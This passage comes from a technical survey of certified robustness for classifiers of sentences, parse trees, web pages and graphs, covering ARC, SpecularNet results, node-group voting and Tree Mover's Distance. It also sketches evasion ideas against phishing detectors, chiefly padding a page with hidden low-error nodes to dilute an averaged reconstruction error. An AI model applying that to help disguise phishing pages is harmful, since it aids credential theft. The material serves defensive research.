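$$H_{j,d} = \{\text{LSTM}(x_j, h) : h \in H_{j-1,d}\} \;\cup\; H_{j-1,d-1},$$

where the second set counts only if the rule allows deleting $x_j$. These sets still grow quickly, so ARC replaces each one with the smallest box that contains it and pushes the boxes through the network with interval arithmetic.

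In a simple example, the state is a single number that starts at 0. At each word, the network halves the state and adds a value for that word: 0.2 for "to", 0.4 for "the", 1.0 for "movie", 0.8 for "film" and 1.2 for "movies". The network calls the text positive if the last state is above 0.5.

| Words of the original read | None deleted | One deleted |
|---|---|---|
| to | 0.2 | 0 |
| to the | 0.5 | [0.2, 0.4] |
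| to the movie (or film, or movies) | [1.05, 1.45] | [0.9, 1.4] |

In the middle row, the box [0.2, 0.4] joins the state for "to" with the state for "the". The lowest final state is 0.9, so the label is positive for all nine variants. Computing the table took five state updates, while running the nine variants separately takes 21. The boxes lose no accuracy here, because the new state always rises with the old state and with the word's value. A real LSTM multiplies some of its numbers together, so its boxes also contain states that no variant reaches.

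The amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, and also with the number of rules and the product of their limits. Zhang and colleagues certified 41.7% of a test set of short film reviews against up to five duplicated words and five synonyms. These changes can produce about $10^{10}$ variants of a single review. Checking the test set took a few minutes on one graphics card.

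### From sentences to parse trees

A Tree-LSTM reads a sentence in the form of its grammatical tree. Each leaf is a word, and each inner node computes its state from the states of its two children. Zhang and colleagues allow three edits, all at the leaves:

- They can replace a word with a synonym.
- They can duplicate a word, which turns its leaf into a node with two identical leaves.
- They can delete a stop word, and its sibling then takes the parent's place.

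The method now works upwards from the leaves. Let $H_v^d$ be a box around the states that node $v$ can have after exactly $d$ deletions below it. The deletions can fall in either branch, so the method tries every split and joins the results:

$$H_v^d \;=\; \text{box}\Big(\bigcup_{d_1 + d_2 = d} \text{TreeLSTM}\big(H_{v_1}^{d_1},\, H_{v_2}^{d_2}\big)\Big).$$

As a special case, if a branch contains only stop words and $d$ is large enough to delete them all, the branch can disappear, and $v$ takes the state of its other child with the remaining deletions. With several rules, the method splits every limit in the same way, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the product of the limits.

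For rules with small limits, Zhang and colleagues could also run the network on every variant to get the true robust accuracy, which nobody can compute for the PDF regions. In the table, each rule may apply up to twice, and all figures are percentages. The LSTM had two possible labels and the Tree-LSTM had five, which explains the large difference in accuracy.

| Network and rules | Accuracy | VRA | True robust accuracy | True robust accuracy after ordinary training |
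|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM: delete, synonym | 82.5 | 72.5 | 77.0 | 68.9 |
| LSTM: duplicate, synonym | 80.2 | 55.4 | 64.0 | 55.1 |
| LSTM: delete, duplicate | 82.6 | 69.4 | 74.6 | 65.2 |
| Tree-LSTM: delete, synonym | 46.4 | 30.9 | 41.9 | 33.8 |
| Tree-LSTM: duplicate, synonym | 46.1 | 17.1 | 37.6 | 17.9 |
| Tree-LSTM: delete, duplicate | 46.5 | 19.2 | 40.0 | 25.7 |

Training with the bounds made both networks more robust but lowered their accuracy by two to four points. As with PDF files, the bounds are of little use on a normally trained network. For the rules in the first row, the normally trained LSTM was robust on 68.9% of the reviews, but ARC could certify only 4.6%.

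The proofs are much weaker for trees. The VRA is 4 to 9 points below the true robust accuracy for the LSTM and 11 to 21 points below it for the Tree-LSTM. One possible reason is that joining the results of many splits makes the boxes larger. Another is the difference in training, since Zhang and colleagues gave the bound-based loss a maximum weight between 0.5 and 1.0 for the LSTM but only between 0.05 and 0.10 for the Tree-LSTM. The table doesn't show how much, if anything, each contributes.

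On longer film reviews with up to two synonyms, a randomized smoothing method called SAFER certified 86.7%, compared with 79.6% for ARC, but its certificates hold only with high probability.

The same method could certify a model of source code against small local rewrites, such as replacing `x > 0` with `0 < x`, which are rules of the kind ARC accepts. Renaming a variable is harder because the new name has to be the same everywhere. A verifier could treat each occurrence separately, which would be sound but would include programs with inconsistent names. The method can't handle pasted material, because nobody can list everything an attacker might insert under /Root/Pages. The boxes of Chen and colleagues work better for that.

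### Web pages

A phishing page imitates a real site to collect passwords, so it has to keep looking like that site. The attacker can still change much of the page tree by adding elements that the browser never shows, reordering tags or replacing one tag with another that looks the same.

Song, Casas and Meo (2026), in *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet*, classify web pages by their domain name and HTML tree. They keep only the names of tags and attributes from the tree. Their network passes information from the leaves up to the root and back down through a mirror image of the tree to reconstruct the numbers that describe each node. They trained it to reconstruct benign pages well and phishing pages badly, so a large reconstruction error indicates phishing.

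The network was trained on pages collected in 2021. It reached an F1 score of 93.9% on a test set from 2023, but its accuracy was only 81.25% on 6,000 sites in a new 2026 test. Song and colleagues then applied attacks from SpacePhish, a published framework for altering the HTML of phishing pages. On one collection, the score fell only from 94.90% to 94.39% under the more advanced attack. On another, it fell from 90.82% to 83.67% under the simple attack and to 73.47% under the advanced one. The test sets were probably small, since the half-point drop would correspond to one page out of 196.

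These are test results, and Song and colleagues explicitly exclude an attacker who knows the model and can redesign the page at will. The formula for the reconstruction error suggests what such an attacker might try. The error is an average over nodes. If a page has $N$ nodes with average error $e$, and the attacker adds $m$ hidden nodes with average error $e_0$, the new average is

$$e' = \frac{N e + m e_0}{N + m}.$$

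If $e$ is twice the detection threshold and $e_0$ is close to zero, adding as many hidden nodes as the page already has brings the error down to the threshold. This is an inference, and it ignores that the network discards most nodes before it computes the error, that the new nodes also affect the errors of the old ones, and that a second score contributes to the verdict. But averaging over all objects caused a similar weakness in Liu and colleagues' detector.

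Deleting random nodes and taking a vote among the resulting copies would suit web pages better than small PDF files. A typical page in the tests of Song and colleagues has about 1,000 nodes, so a deletion rate of 97% leaves about 30. The guarantee would still cover only about 21 insertions if 95% of the copies are classified as phishing, and an attacker can freely add hidden elements.

A defender could instead remove every invisible element before classifying the page, as with the normal form for variable names. Hidden insertions would then have no effect. But the guarantee would depend on the program that decides what is visible, and an attacker could get around that program with text in the background colour or a script that hides elements after the page loads.

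### Counting changes to a graph

Graphs have no root or branches, so subtree distance has no direct equivalent. The simplest region limits how many edges the attacker can change. A graph can be written as a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 where two nodes are connected. The region given earlier for lists of zeros and ones, with separate limits for additions and removals, then applies unchanged, and randomized smoothing can certify it.

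The table depends on how the nodes are numbered. If three nodes in a row have edges 1–2 and 2–3, renumbering them so that node 1 is in the middle gives edges 1–2 and 1–3. The table now differs in two edges, but the graph is the same. If the classifier ignores the numbering, as graph neural networks usually do, a certificate for up to $r$ changed edges also covers every renumbering of every graph in the region.

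Voting certifies a graph's label against changes to its nodes and edges. The method divides the nodes into groups by a fixed rule and, for each group, classifies the small graph made of its nodes and the edges between them. Inserting a node, with any number of edges, changes only the graph of that node's group, and therefore at most one vote. Deleting a node or changing an edge between two existing nodes also changes at most one vote. If 40 of 50 groups vote malicious, the lead is 30, and the label stays the same after any 14 such changes.

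If the nodes of a PDF were divided into groups by object number, an attacker could renumber every object and reshuffle all the groups without changing the document. Renumbering has no effect if the nodes are divided by type instead. All pasted nodes of one type then fall into one group, so 300 copies of a bare page affect no more votes than one copy. Pasting in a real report would affect many groups, because it contains many types of object. Dividing the nodes also lowers accuracy, because with 50 groups each classifier sees about 2% of the nodes and only the edges among them.

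### Tree Mover's Distance

These certificates count changes regardless of how much each one affects the network. Chuang and Jegelka (2022), in *Tree Mover's Distance*, define a distance based on the network's computation. A node's computation tree shows which other nodes its numbers depend on. The node is the root, its neighbours are the children, their neighbours are the grandchildren, and so on to a chosen depth.

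The distance between two such trees, $T_a$ and $T_b$, compares the roots and then the children:

$$\text{TD}(T_a, T_b) = \lVert x_a - x_b \rVert + w \cdot \text{OT}(\text{children of } a, \text{children of } b).$$

Here $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the roots' features, $w$ is a weight that depends on the depth, and OT is the smallest total distance over all ways to pair the children, measured with the same distance one level down. If one root has fewer children, blank trees make up the difference, each a single node whose features are all zero. The Tree Mover's Distance (TMD) between two graphs is the smallest total distance over all ways to pair their computation trees.

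TMD takes polynomial time to compute because pairing the children is an easy problem and the recursion works level by level, whereas unordered tree edit distance is NP-hard. Chuang and Jegelka measured 0.34 seconds per pair for graphs of about 30 nodes and 32 seconds for graphs of about 284. An analyst can therefore check whether a particular attack stayed within a given distance.

Their theorem limits how far the network's output $h$ can move. In each layer, a function $\phi_l$ processes the sum of a node's numbers and its neighbours' numbers, and a last function turns the sum over all nodes into a score. Let $K_l$ be the Lipschitz constant of the function in layer $l$, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a network with $L$ layers,

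$$|h(G) - h(G')| \;\le\; K_1 K_2 \cdots K_{L+1} \cdot \text{TMD}(G, G'),$$

where the computation trees have depth $L+1$ and the weights come from Pascal's triangle. If the score is positive and larger than the right-hand side, its sign cannot change. The bound also requires the layer functions to turn zero into zero, because an isolated node with zero features adds nothing to the distance and must add nothing to the score.

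### A small Lipschitz bound

Take a one-layer network where every node has the feature 1 and every Lipschitz constant is 1, so the weight $w$ is also 1. The layer adds each node's feature to those of its neighbours, and the score is the sum over all nodes minus 4. A node with $d$ neighbours contributes $1 + d$, so a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges scores $n + 2m - 4$. Three nodes in a row score $3 + 4 - 4 = 3$.

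The computation trees have depth 2, so each tree is a node with its neighbours as children. The three nodes start with one, two and one children, and removing one edge leaves them with one, one and none. The pairing with the smallest total distance leaves two children unmatched, and each adds 1 to the total because its distance from a blank tree is 1. The TMD is therefore 2.

By the theorem, the score then moves by at most 2, so it stays at 1 or above and the label cannot change. Removing both edges gives a distance of 4, which exceeds the score of 3, so the bound no longer guarantees the label. The bound is exact here, because removing one edge lowers the score to 1 and removing both lowers it to −1.

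In this network, a new node with one edge adds 3 to the distance, 1 for the node and 2 for the edge. The PDF that got past Gmail gained 12,188 objects, so its distance would be about 36,564 if each object added one edge. TMD therefore has the same difficulty with pasted pages as tree edit distance.

Some large changes to a graph leave the tree mover's distance (TMD) at zero. For example, turning two separate triangles into a ring of six nodes takes four edge changes, but every node in both graphs has two neighbours. If all the node features are equal, the computation trees are identical, so the distance is zero and a message-passing graph neural network always gives both graphs the same score. A certificate based on TMD correctly covers this change, whether or not the two graphs deserve the same label.

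In practice, the product of the constants is the main obstacle. A network with three layers and a constant of 3 in each of its four functions has a product of 81. A score of 10 then allows a distance of only 0.12, far less than the distance produced by changing one edge when the features are 1. Chuang and Jegelka report a reasonably tight bound in experiments on molecules, but they estimated the constant from sampled pairs of graphs. A sampled maximum can be lower than the true constant, so their bound applies only to the experiments and isn't a certificate.

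The object-graph detector for PDF files uses almost the same kind of layer, so the theorem could in principle apply to it. This would require computing the constants of the detector's layers, and probably training the detector to keep those constants small.

| Object | Edits | Method | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code, naming methods | Up to five meaning-preserving rewrites | Adversarial training, Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Better scores under the attacks tried, no proof |
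| Program code, finding clones | 51 kinds of rewrite together | Testing, Xu and colleagues | Large losses for most tree-based detectors, no proof |
| Sentences and parse trees | A limited number of deletions, duplications and synonyms | Dynamic programming over boxes, Zhang and colleagues | The same label for every variant |
| Web pages | HTML changes that keep the look | Testing, Song and colleagues | Scores under two attacks, no proof |
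| Graphs | Up to $r$ inserted or deleted nodes, with any edges | Voting over groups of nodes | The same label while $2r$ is smaller than the lead |
| Graphs | Any edits within a given TMD | Lipschitz bound, Chuang and Jegelka | A limit on how far the score can move |
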